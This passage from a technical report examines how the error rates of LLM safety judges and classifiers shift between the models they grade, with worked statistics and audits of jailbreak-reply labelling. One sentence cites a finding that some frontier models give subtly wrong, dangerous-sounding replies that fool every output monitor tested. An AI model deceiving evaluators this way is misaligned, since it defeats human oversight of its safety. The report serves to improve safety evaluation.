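| The patients are sicker | Real | The model's harmful replies go further past the line |
| Earlier tests decide who gets this one | Real | A filter removes the most blatant replies before the judge sees them |
| The person reading the test expects more disease | Real | The judge's instructions say that the replies come from jailbreaks |
| The study excludes patients who are hard to classify | Artefact | The evaluator drops replies on which human readers disagreed |
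| Only some patients get the reference test, or they get different ones | Artefact | People mostly check replies that the judge flagged |
| The reference test makes mistakes | Artefact | Human readers mislabel some replies |

Mistakes in the human labels can look like the spectrum effect. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on two models, and human readers mislabel a random 5% of replies from each. If half of the first model's replies are harmful, the judge will have a measured sensitivity of 0.86 and a measured specificity of 0.91. If 5% of the second model's replies are harmful, the measured sensitivity will be only 0.48 and the measured specificity 0.95. Sensitivity drops so far because half of the replies that people labelled harmful are actually harmless. An evaluator would conclude that the judge misses far more harm on the second model, although it is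 equally accurate on both.

This artefact makes measured sensitivity rise and measured specificity fall as prevalence increases, the same pattern as in the medical findings. It may therefore explain part of the trend in the 2023 analysis. For safety judges, the remedy is to have a second person check the labels, especially when harmful replies are rare.

### Clear and borderline replies

Suppose a judge catches 98% of clearly harmful replies, such as a complete recipe for a poison, but only 60% of borderline ones, such as an outline with some steps missing. It passes 99% of clear refusals but only 70% of harmless partial answers, which discuss the dangerous topic without giving usable help. Suppose also that the calibration model mostly refuses or complies in full, while the new model gives many more answers in between.

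| | Calibration model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies: clear / borderline | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79 |
| Harmless replies: clear refusals / partial answers | 95% / 5% | 70% / 30% |
| Specificity | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.98 | 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.90 |

Both rates fall, although the judge treats each kind of reply exactly as before. Brenner and Gefeller argue that the two rates move in opposite directions when a population shifts along the scale as a whole, but here the two groups have moved towards the cut from opposite sides. An evaluator therefore can't tell the direction of the error from a change in the harm rate alone.

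The next table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the new model's flagged rate, using the calibration model's error rates before rounding.

| New model's true harm rate | Flagged rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

The correction is worst when harmful replies are rare. With a true rate of 2%, the estimate is nearly five times too high, because the extra false alarms apply to 98% of the replies. Lower sensitivity lowers the estimate but affects only the harmful replies. The two errors cancel at a harm rate of about 39%.

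If readers record how clear-cut each calibration reply is, the transport formula from the section on stable error rates can use this as its recorded feature. The weights are as hard to estimate as they were for hedged replies, because clear-cut replies make up half of the new model's harmful replies but 62% of those the judge flags.

### How training changes the mix

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a change in training whose effect was similar to the shift in this example. OpenAI ran o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on 620 prompts related to biological risks, and a grading model rated the harmfulness of the unsafe replies on four levels. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies moderate or high, the top two levels, but only 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

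Human ratings of replies to a different set of prompts, about illicit behaviour, suggest a smaller shift in the same direction. Reviewers scored each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the researchers counted scores of 0 and 1 as unsafe. The unsafe share fell from about 15% for o3 to 10% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the share of all replies scored 0 fell by half. Replies scored 0 therefore fell by about a quarter as a proportion of unsafe replies.

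The harmless replies changed too. In a controlled experiment where only the safety training differed, safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness with the new training, on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety education scores 2, and a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3. The new training replaced many refusals with more detailed replies, which give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

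OpenAI measured the change in the mix but not its effect on a judge calibrated on the older model. As a rough guide, if the invented judge above caught 98% of the moderate and high replies and 60% of the rest, its sensitivity on the biological prompts would be 0.76 for o3 and 0.66 for GPT-5 Thinking.

A new model's harmful replies could also be more clear-cut. If the model becomes more capable without this kind of training, its harmful replies may be more complete and easier to recognise, and the judge's sensitivity measured on the old model would then be too low for the new one.

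### Do judges make more mistakes near the line?

The argument also only holds if safety judges are less accurate on borderline replies. Several recent checks support this, but none compares a judge's sensitivity on clear and borderline replies from two models.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to sort replies into refused, complied and deflected, where a deflected reply neither refuses nor delivers what the user asked for. Two people independently labelled 300 of the replies without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the judge almost exactly about refusals. Most of the disagreements were over replies that the judge called deflected and the people called complied. The two people had a kappa of 0.95 with each other (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but each had a kappa of only about 0.6 with the judge. The disputed replies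 were hard for the judge but apparently not for careful readers, so an evaluator can't find the difficult cases just by looking for replies that people disagree about.

Some of the difficulty in judging borderline replies comes from vague instructions. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for Bangla, two language models judged 24,267 replies. They agreed 81.9% of the time on whether the model had behaved correctly, but only 48.2% of the time on whether it had complied, mainly because they interpreted the yes-or-no question about compliance differently when a reply was partial or redirected the user. A reply could count as compliance and still get a compliance score of zero. Such disagreement would matter more for a model that gives more partial answers.

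*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides human severity labels that can help estimate how much severity might explain. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts across four kinds of harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them. People then labelled every prompt and reply as safe or as low, medium or high severity. The harmful replies were generally less severe than the harmful prompts. The 854 harmful prompts included 236 rated low, 274 medium and 344 high, while the 141 harmful replies included 95 rated low, 39 medium and 7 high.

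A GPT-5 grader using the same severity scale for both had a sensitivity of 0.92 on the prompts but only 0.48 on the replies. Its specificity, calculated from the published precision and counts, was about the same on both, at 0.96 and 0.95. The replies were milder, but differences between the three severity levels can explain at most 12 points of the 44-point drop in sensitivity. Even if all the harmful prompts the grader missed were low-severity, it caught about 70% of the harmful prompts at that level. If it had caught the same share of low-severity replies and all the more severe ones, its sensitivity on the replies would have been 0.80.

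The rest must come from something else, such as variation within each level or the length of the replies. The typical reply had 221 tokens and the typical prompt 21, so the harmful part of a reply may be surrounded by much more harmless text. This comparison is also between prompts and replies, and two models' replies would usually be more alike. It supports recording severity, but also suggests that severity doesn't fully explain how hard a reply is to judge.

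### When the judge is weaker than the model

A reply can also be hard to judge because the judge isn't capable enough. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same instructions and the same replies to jailbreak prompts, 900 from Qwen2.5-7B and 900 from Gemma-3-12B. Each judge labeled every reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reference for comparing the judges, not as ground truth.

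The small judges mostly recognised refusals but tended to label compliant replies as evasive. On the Gemma replies, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference 78% of the time without labelling a single reply compliant. Of the 128 replies the reference labelled compliant, Llama labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. Agreement was still high because the reference labelled 71.6% of all the replies as refusals. An evaluator who calibrated this judge on a model that nearly always refuses would see good overall accuracy and have very few harmful replies that could reveal the problem.

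The way a reply presented its content also affected whether the judges recognised it as compliant. On the Qwen replies, the judge Qwen3-8B recognised only 53 of the 152 compliant replies overall, but 8 of the 10 whose prompts had demonstrated compliance with examples. Llama-3.1-8B recognised none of the 26 compliant replies that presented their content as fiction. The judges' instructions mentioned fiction and disclaimers as signs of evasion, and Bin Safi suggests that small judges react to those signs without checking whether the reply still gives harmful detail. This explanation has not been tested, which would require changing the instructions.

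Size did not determine the judges' ranking. gpt-oss-20b recognised slightly more of the Qwen replies labelled compliant in the reference than the much larger gpt-oss-120b did, and both recognised nearly all of them. In a small human check, people rated about 27% of the Qwen replies compliant, against 17% in the reference, and about 28% of the Gemma replies, against 15%. These results show that weak judges can fail on the replies that matter, but they don't isolate the effect of the gap between judge and model, because the models under test were small too.

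The best measurements of that gap concern right and wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They treated "correct" as the positive label, so the share of wrong answers a judge rejects corresponds to sensitivity in this report. They measured this share on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, to keep the comparison fair.

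Stronger models' mistakes were much harder for the judges to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The judges accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution. The pattern held across all three subjects and with reasoning models.

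Reusing the judge's sensitivity from the weaker model here would greatly underestimate the stronger model's error rate. Suppose 30% of the stronger model's answers are wrong, and the judge catches 17% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers from either model. It would reject 12.1% of all the stronger model's answers. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity of 0.68 from the weaker model gives an error rate of 3.6%, less than an eighth of the true 30%.

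A stronger judge may not solve the problem. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a judge shrank as the models under test became stronger, because both judges missed more mistakes. The models in this experiment are now old, but *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a newer evaluation of research agents, also finds that the kind of error matters. Several leading models spotted badly structured tool use fairly easily but had much more trouble spotting claims that the evidence did not support.

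Applying these findings to safety judges is an inference, and whether it holds depends on the labelling rule. A judge can recognise a racial slur or a threat without solving anything. But if the rule depends on whether a reply would materially help someone make a weapon, as the MLCommons rule does, the judge may need to know whether the instructions work. A judge without that knowledge could miss a dangerous answer in unfamiliar technical language, or flag an impressive-looking one whose instructions would fail. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models answer harmful requests with replies that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, and that these replies fooled every output-based monitor it tested.

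Recording severity in the calibration set does not solve this problem, because a weaker model may never have written the kind of reply that the judge gets wrong. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical study of systems that check AI output in several stages, assigns each answer its own chance of being wrongly accepted. It concludes that researchers must test a checker on the mistakes of the model it will check, since a checker can do very well on random errors or errors from other models and still miss the ones this model tends to make.

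## What audits across several models have found

Differences in style and severity are good reasons to expect a judge's error rates to change from one model to another. To test this, researchers have to run the same judge on replies from several models and determine the true labels for a random sample of each model's replies, including those the judge passed. Paying people to label replies is expensive. The most complete audit avoids this cost by using exam questions, so the true labels come from an answer key.

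### Two models marked against an answer key

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers. Each judge saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct option. An answer counted as truly correct if its letter matched the key. The study measures correctness, not safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

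Both models answered the same questions, and the judges' instructions and the answer key stayed the same. This removes the selection nodes on the request, the true label and the verdict from the causal diagram, so any difference in error rates beyond chance has to come from the replies. Fiedler measured the error rates on a random third of the questions and kept the rest for testing corrections.

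| Subject | Judge | Correct answers accepted: Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | Wrong answers rejected: Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 74.6% / 98.8% | 34.8% / 39.5% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 74.6% / 97.5% | 43.5% / 55.3% |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 88.7% / 94.7% | 50.9% / 56.9% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 87.8% / 91.9% | 76.4% / 75.2% |
| Law | Mistral Large | 86.2% / 84.2% | 27.9% / 34.2% |
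| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 76.8% / 85.0% | 62.4% / 63.7% |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 70.5% / 65.0% | 63.7% / 79.6% |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 47.5% / 51.2% | 89.1% / 91.5% |

In four of the table's 16 comparisons between the two models, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The largest difference is in biology, where the share of correct answers that Mistral Large accepted was 24 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval from 18 to 31 points. The judge Gemma 4 31B had almost the same gap, although it comes from the same family as Gemma 3. Mistral Large also accepted a smaller share of Gemma 3's correct answers in mathematics and rejected a smaller share of its wrong answers in engineering. None of the differences in law is clear, but the intervals extend about 8 points either side of the estimates, so moderate differences are still possible.

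Youden's J can understate a difference like the one in engineering. Mistral Large's rejection rate for Gemma 3's wrong answers was 16 percentage points lower, but its acceptance rate for Gemma 3's correct answers was 5 points higher. These differences partly cancel in J, which differs by only 0.10, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Fiedler then used the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to correct both models' scores, as an evaluator might if they had labels for an existing model but not for a new one. The next table gives Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

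| Subject | Judge | True gap | Gap in raw verdicts | Gap after correction with Qwen's error rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
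| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to +1.1) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) |

Six of the eight intervals exclude the true gap. In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, with 76.6% of its answers correct against Qwen's 71.8%, but the corrected scores make it look far worse. On Qwen's answers, the judge Mistral Large almost never rejected a correct answer and caught only 39.5% of the wrong ones. It rejected 30.1% of Gemma 3's answers. If its error rates were the same for both models, about three quarters of Gemma 3's answers would be wrong, so the correction gives Gemma 3 a score of 24.4%. The equivalent mistake in a safety evaluation would be to report a harm rate of 76% for a model whose true rate is 23%.

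Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates never changes which model comes out ahead, provided the judge is better than chance, because the correction divides the raw gap between them by J. With Mistral Large in biology, a raw gap of −12.7 points divided by 0.38 becomes about −33 points. If the judge's raw verdicts favour the wrong model, the correction makes the error larger.

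The mathematics results may be more worrying in practice, because the judges' error rates looked fairly similar for the two models. The models were almost exactly tied, yet Qwen came out ahead in both corrected comparisons, with intervals that exclude zero. In law, Mistral Large was too weak a judge for the correction to be useful. It accepted about 70% of the answers from two models that were right only about a third of the time, and the corrected gap could be anywhere from −7 to +37 points.

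Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but did not always give a useful answer. In mathematics, the corrected gaps were −3.7 and −0.8 points, with intervals that included the true values. In biology with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A method that relies more on each model's own labels when the judge is poor got the direction of the biology gap right but estimated its size at about +14 points. Much of the overestimate probably came from the random split between calibration and test questions. The published rates imply that Gemma 3 got 193 of the 239 biology calibration questions right and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions.

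Fiedler doesn't explain why the judges rejected so many of Gemma 3's correct biology answers. Both judges accepted 74.6% of them, which suggests that the cause is in the replies rather than in one judge's behavior. The judges may have assessed the reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final letter. If Gemma 3 often reached the right letter through poor reasoning, a judge that followed its instructions would reject those answers, and each rejection would appear in the table as a mistake. A safety evaluation has the same problem if the judge's instructions differ from the rule that human readers apply.

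### A safety audit with near-chance results

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety judges: Aegis Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to four openly available models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B), using five prompting methods that included simply asking. People scored 6,642 replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers then compared the judges' verdicts with these labels.

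The paper's main comparison used 2,746 replies, selected so that each combination of model and prompting method had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. In a balanced set like this, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 50%. The judges did little better. The paper gives their average accuracy across all requests as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

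Accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. When the researchers asked for the harmful content directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies (J = −0.10) and 58% of Gemma 27B's (J = 0.16). On average across judges and prompting methods, the smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found the reverse for wrong answers to exam questions, where stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch.

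The effect of the prompting method also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests were among the hardest to judge, while Gemma 27B's were considerably easier. An evaluator therefore couldn't measure a prompting method's effect on error rates for one model and apply the same adjustment to another. How much the effect varies between models is uncertain, because the balanced set has only about 137 replies for each combination of model and method. The 13-point difference between Llama and Gemma has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the researchers chose this pair from many as an example.

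If a judge does badly because it flags replies too readily or too rarely, moving its threshold would help. Schwinn and colleagues checked for this using AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's replies, AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the prompting method, so no threshold would have made it a good judge of those replies. Replies from Qwen 3 32B tended to be easier to judge.

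The published label figures contain two errors. First, Schwinn and colleagues give the total as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside workers to label 4,272, which makes 6,642, and the ICML listing of *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the same total. Second, they report 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because they say that each score from 1 to 5 was less common than the one before, so the three harmful scores could cover at most 60% of the replies.

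Errors in the human labels are unlikely to explain the poor results. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. If 5% of all the labels were wrong at random, nearly a fifth of the replies labelled harmful would really be harmless, because harmless replies were much more common. Even so, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced set. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may instead arise because they applied a different rule from the human readers. The human readers looked for willingness to comply, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

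### What happens when people label only flagged replies

The main problem with this audit is how the researchers chose the replies to label. They first ran another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, on everything the models had written, and had people label only the replies it flagged. They did this because most attempts to elicit harmful content fail, and one of their methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling a random sample would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

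Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises when only some patients get the reference test, and it is one of the artefacts that Leeflang and colleagues list. The invented example below shows how large it can be. A model has written 1,000 replies, and people label only those that a first judge flags. The evaluator wants to know a second judge's error rates.

| Kind of reply | Number | First judge flags, so people label | Second judge flags, of all | Second judge flags, of those labelled |
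|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Harmless partial answer | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Plain refusal | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 1,000 replies, the second judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92 (830/900). On the 160 labelled replies, its sensitivity is still 0.80, but it passes only 24 of the 80 harmless ones, so its specificity appears to be 0.30 and its accuracy is 55%. Its specificity appears lower on this set because the first judge removed all the plain refusals, which the second judge classifies perfectly, and left only the harmless replies that are easiest to mistake for harmful ones.

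The sensitivity estimate can also be wrong. In the example, the second judge caught 16 of the 20 harmful replies that the first judge missed. If it had the same blind spots as the first judge and missed all 20, its true sensitivity would be 0.64. The estimate from the labelled replies would still be 0.80, because nobody labelled those 20.

The judges in the audit seem to make some of the same mistakes. One was right on 54% of all replies, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, the two figures would be about the same.

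The filter also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose a second model's replies match those in the table, except that the first judge wrongly flags 80 of its plain refusals. The second judge gives the same verdicts for both models, but its specificity on the labelled replies would be 0.65 for the second model instead of 0.30, and its accuracy on a balanced set would be about 73% instead of 55%. The difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 27B might therefore come from StrongREJECT rather than the HarmBench classifier.

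The same classifier did far better on the unfiltered replies that Gao used, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.84. On a balanced set, those rates would give an accuracy of about 90%. The filter probably explains much of the gap, but the replies and labelling rules also differed, and Gao used a set made to validate this classifier.

The near-chance results still suggest that running one of these four judges on replies that StrongREJECT has flagged would do little to separate real harm from false alarms. The labels also give StrongREJECT's precision on these replies, about 22%, which supports the researchers' finding that false alarms can greatly inflate reported jailbreak success rates. The researchers correct for this by multiplying the flagged rate by precision. This gives the share of replies that are both flagged and harmful, so it leaves out any harm that StrongREJECT missed.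 An evaluator who wants sensitivity and specificity also has to label a sample of the passed replies and weight it to represent all of them.

### Unfiltered replies from ten models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, avoided the filter. They used the HarmBench validation set, as Gao did, and grouped the replies by the model that wrote them. They then tested nine safety classifiers on the replies from each of the ten models that had enough to analyse (33 to 69 each).

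They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which reaches 100% only if a classifier makes no mistakes. The table gives scores for six of the classifiers on four of the models.

| Safety classifier | Qwen (62 replies) | OpenChat (38) | Llama 2 (69) | Zephyr (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama version) | 100.0% | 89.4% | 70.6% | 94.5% |
| WildGuard | 91.3% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
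| Llama Guard 2 | 88.9% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.4% | 76.4% | 60.0% | 87.7% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 66.7% | 76.2% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 66.7% | 78.3% | 31.2% | 89.3% |

The scores vary widely, but the differences don't show that sensitivity or specificity changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 depends on how common the positive class is. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have an F1 score of 90% if half of the replies were harmful, and 64% if a tenth were. Eight of the nine classifiers had their lowest score on Llama 2, as would happen if Llama 2 gave fewer harmful replies. A few mistakes can also produce a large gap. The HarmBench classifier made none on Qwen's 62 replies, and it would score its 70.6% on Llama 2 if it caught six harmful replies and made five mistakes in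 69 replies.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its F1 score rises with the share of replies that are harmful. Every judge whose error rates carried over from one model to another would therefore score higher on the model with the larger share of harmful replies. Seven of the nine classifiers scored higher on Qwen than on OpenChat, but both versions of Aegis Guard scored about ten points lower on Qwen. A difference in harm rates can't explain both results, so either at least one classifier's error rates differed between the two models or the small samples gave a misleading order. The two versions of Aegis Guard are closely related, so they shouldn't count as two independent exceptions.

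Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training data matters. They report that Aegis Guard was trained on replies from Mistral, while WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on replies from a more diverse set of models. Across all ten models, WildGuard's F1 score ranged from 80.0% to 94.5%, and that of the defensive version of Aegis Guard ranged from 31.2% to 89.3%. These results fit their explanation but don't isolate the effect of training data, because the classifiers differ in other ways and the same change in harm rate shifts F1 more for a judge that raises many false alarms.

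The classifiers' confidence was no more consistent across models than their verdicts. On average, WildGuard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 9 points on Qwen's replies and 37 points on Koala's. Such small samples tend to exaggerate this gap, but an evaluator who uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts still shouldn't assume that a calibration done on one model will hold for another.

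### Evidence for stable error rates

Some findings suggest that error rates are more stable across models. In Fiedler's mathematics and engineering results, the judge Gemma 4 31B had rates within about 4 points of each other on the two models, and 12 of the 16 differences across all subjects could be due to chance. Hu reports a broader kind of stability in *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety classifiers on seven public benchmarks, using about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from each.

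Hu found that each judge tends to err in one direction, either flagging harmless items or missing harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items on average and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Hu subtracted each judge's miss rate from its false-alarm rate and ranked the judges by the result. Leaving out any one benchmark changed neither the ranking nor any judge's main type of error. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the error rates very little.

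The rates themselves were much less stable. Each cell below gives the share of harmless items flagged, then the share of harmful items missed.

| Judge | Average of seven benchmarks | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis | ToxiChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% / 8% | 66% / 13% | 97% / 0% | 83% / 3% | 86% / 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 10% | 22% / 38% | 36% / 0% | 65% / 4% | 27% / 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% / 8% | 36% / 13% | 34% / 0% | 30% / 6% | 7% / 13% |
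| OLMo 2 7B | 10% / 54% | 7% / 94% | 9% / 16% | 41% / 21% | 2% / 66% |

Llama 3.1 8B had more false alarms than misses on all seven benchmarks, so a strong tendency can persist across very different material. The other models were less consistent. Mistral 7B usually had more false alarms but had more misses on BeaverTails, while OLMo 2 7B usually had more misses but had more false alarms on Aegis. Hu's check could not detect such reversals, because each recalculated average still included six of the seven benchmarks.

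The Rogan–Gladen correction requires more than a stable tendency. If an evaluator used OLMo 2 7B's error rates on XSTest to correct the judge's verdicts on BeaverTails, the corrected harm rate would be −3%, which is impossible. The judge flagged about 6.5% of the BeaverTails items, and the true harm rate was 50%.

These benchmarks also differ far more than two models' replies to the same requests would. BeaverTails is the only one that consists entirely of request–reply pairs, and most of the others contain user prompts or statements about people. According to Liu and colleagues, all the BeaverTails replies come from a single model, Alpaca 7B. Hu's results therefore show that a judge's error rates vary with the kind of material, but not how much they vary between models.

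Hu's results do support keeping the judge's instructions exactly the same. Hu asked some of the judges to answer (A) for harmful and (B) for harmless, then swapped the letters. Before the swap, OLMo 2 7B missed 80% of the harmful items on a benchmark of everyday moral judgments and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, study how to choose a judge for comparing models, although Fiedler describes them as studying judges' error rates across assistant models. They recommend picking the judge with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of five models, this rule picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing by plain accuracy. These results are not evidence that error rates are stable across models, because each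 simulated judge was given the same error rates on all five. Collot and colleagues state this as an assumption and warn that a judge's preference for its own model family could make it false.

They also recommend that the labelled set include replies from several models, to capture errors specific to each. This helps only if the evaluator calculates error rates separately for each model. In Fiedler's biology data, Mistral Large's acceptance rate for correct answers would be 86% if the two models were pooled, which is 11 points too high for Gemma 3 and 13 points too low for Qwen.

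## How large a mismatch matters and how to test for one

A judge will rarely have exactly the same error rates on two models, so an evaluator needs to know how large a difference would invalidate the result. That depends on the new model's harm rate as well as on the judge.

### From a change in error rates to an error in the harm rate

Suppose the evaluator puts the calibration model's sensitivity and specificity, Se and Sp, into the Rogan–Gladen correction. On the new model, the judge's true values are Se + ΔSe and Sp + ΔSp. If the new model's harm rate is π, the judge flags a share

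(Se + ΔSe)·π + (1 − Sp − ΔSp)(1 − π)

of its replies. With the old error rates it would have flagged Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π), and the correction turns that share into exactly π. The two shares differ by π·ΔSe − (1 − π)·ΔSp, and the correction divides this difference by J. The corrected harm rate is therefore wrong by

bias = [π·ΔSe − (1 − π)·ΔSp] / J,

where J is the calibration value. Fiedler derives the same formula for a model's accuracy.

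The judge in the first section's example had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. Suppose that on a new model its sensitivity is the same but its specificity is 0.92, and that 2% of the new model's replies are harmful. The judge flags 0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 98% = 9.64% of the replies. The correction gives (0.0964 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5.5%, nearly three times the true rate. The formula gives the same error of 3.5 points (0.98 × 0.03 / 0.85).

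A fall of three points in sensitivity would have done almost no damage at this harm rate.

| True harm rate | Bias if specificity falls by 3 points | Bias if sensitivity falls by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +3.5 points | −0.004 points |
| 2% | +3.5 points | −0.07 points |
| 10% | +3.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 50% | +1.8 points | −1.8 points |

At a harm rate of 2%, there are 49 harmless replies for every harmful one, so a change in specificity affects 49 times as many replies as an equal change in sensitivity. A change in sensitivity can still cause a large relative error. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and specificity stayed the same, the corrected rate would be 1.3% instead of 2%, an error of only 0.7 percentage points but a third of the true rate.

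Epidemiologists faced this problem in an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the survey's updated estimate that 1.2% of people had been infected, before weighting for demographics. One reanalysis put the test's specificity between 98.8% and 99.8%, so 0.2% to 1.2% of uninfected people could have tested positive. That range is about as wide as the estimated infection rate, and the reanalysis could not rule out a rate of zero. The test's sensitivity was far less certain, at 64% to 91%, but it mattered less because so few people had been infected.

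In the worked example, the correction helped even with the wrong specificity, since 5.5% is closer to 2% than the raw 9.64%. But it can also make the estimate worse. If the judge's specificity on the new model were 0.98, it would flag 3.8% of the replies, which is 1.8 points too high. The correction would then subtract more false alarms than the judge raised and give an impossible −1.5%.

### Comparing two models

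When one of the two models is the calibration model, its corrected rate is right on average, so all the bias in the comparison comes from the other model's rate. Suppose the calibration model's true harm rate is 4% and the new model's is 2%. With the error rates above, the evaluator would report about 4% for the calibration model and 5.5% for the new one, and would wrongly conclude that the new model is more harmful.

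Comparing two new models is less risky if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose its specificity is 0.92 on both, and the models' true harm rates are 2% and 4%. The corrected rates are 5.5% and 7.4%. Both are far too high, but the gap between them is 1.9 points, close to the true gap of 2. An evaluator can't assume that the errors will cancel like this, because two new models can differ from each other as much as from the old one.

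Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, using a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. In one set of simulations, J was always 0.05 higher on the second model. Even this difference made the intervals from shared error rates too narrow at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as the judge got worse. In the other set, J was 0.3 on the first model, and the difference in J between the models rose from 0 to 0.3. By the time that difference reached 0.3, correcting with shared error rates gave a larger bias than using the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference in accuracy less often.

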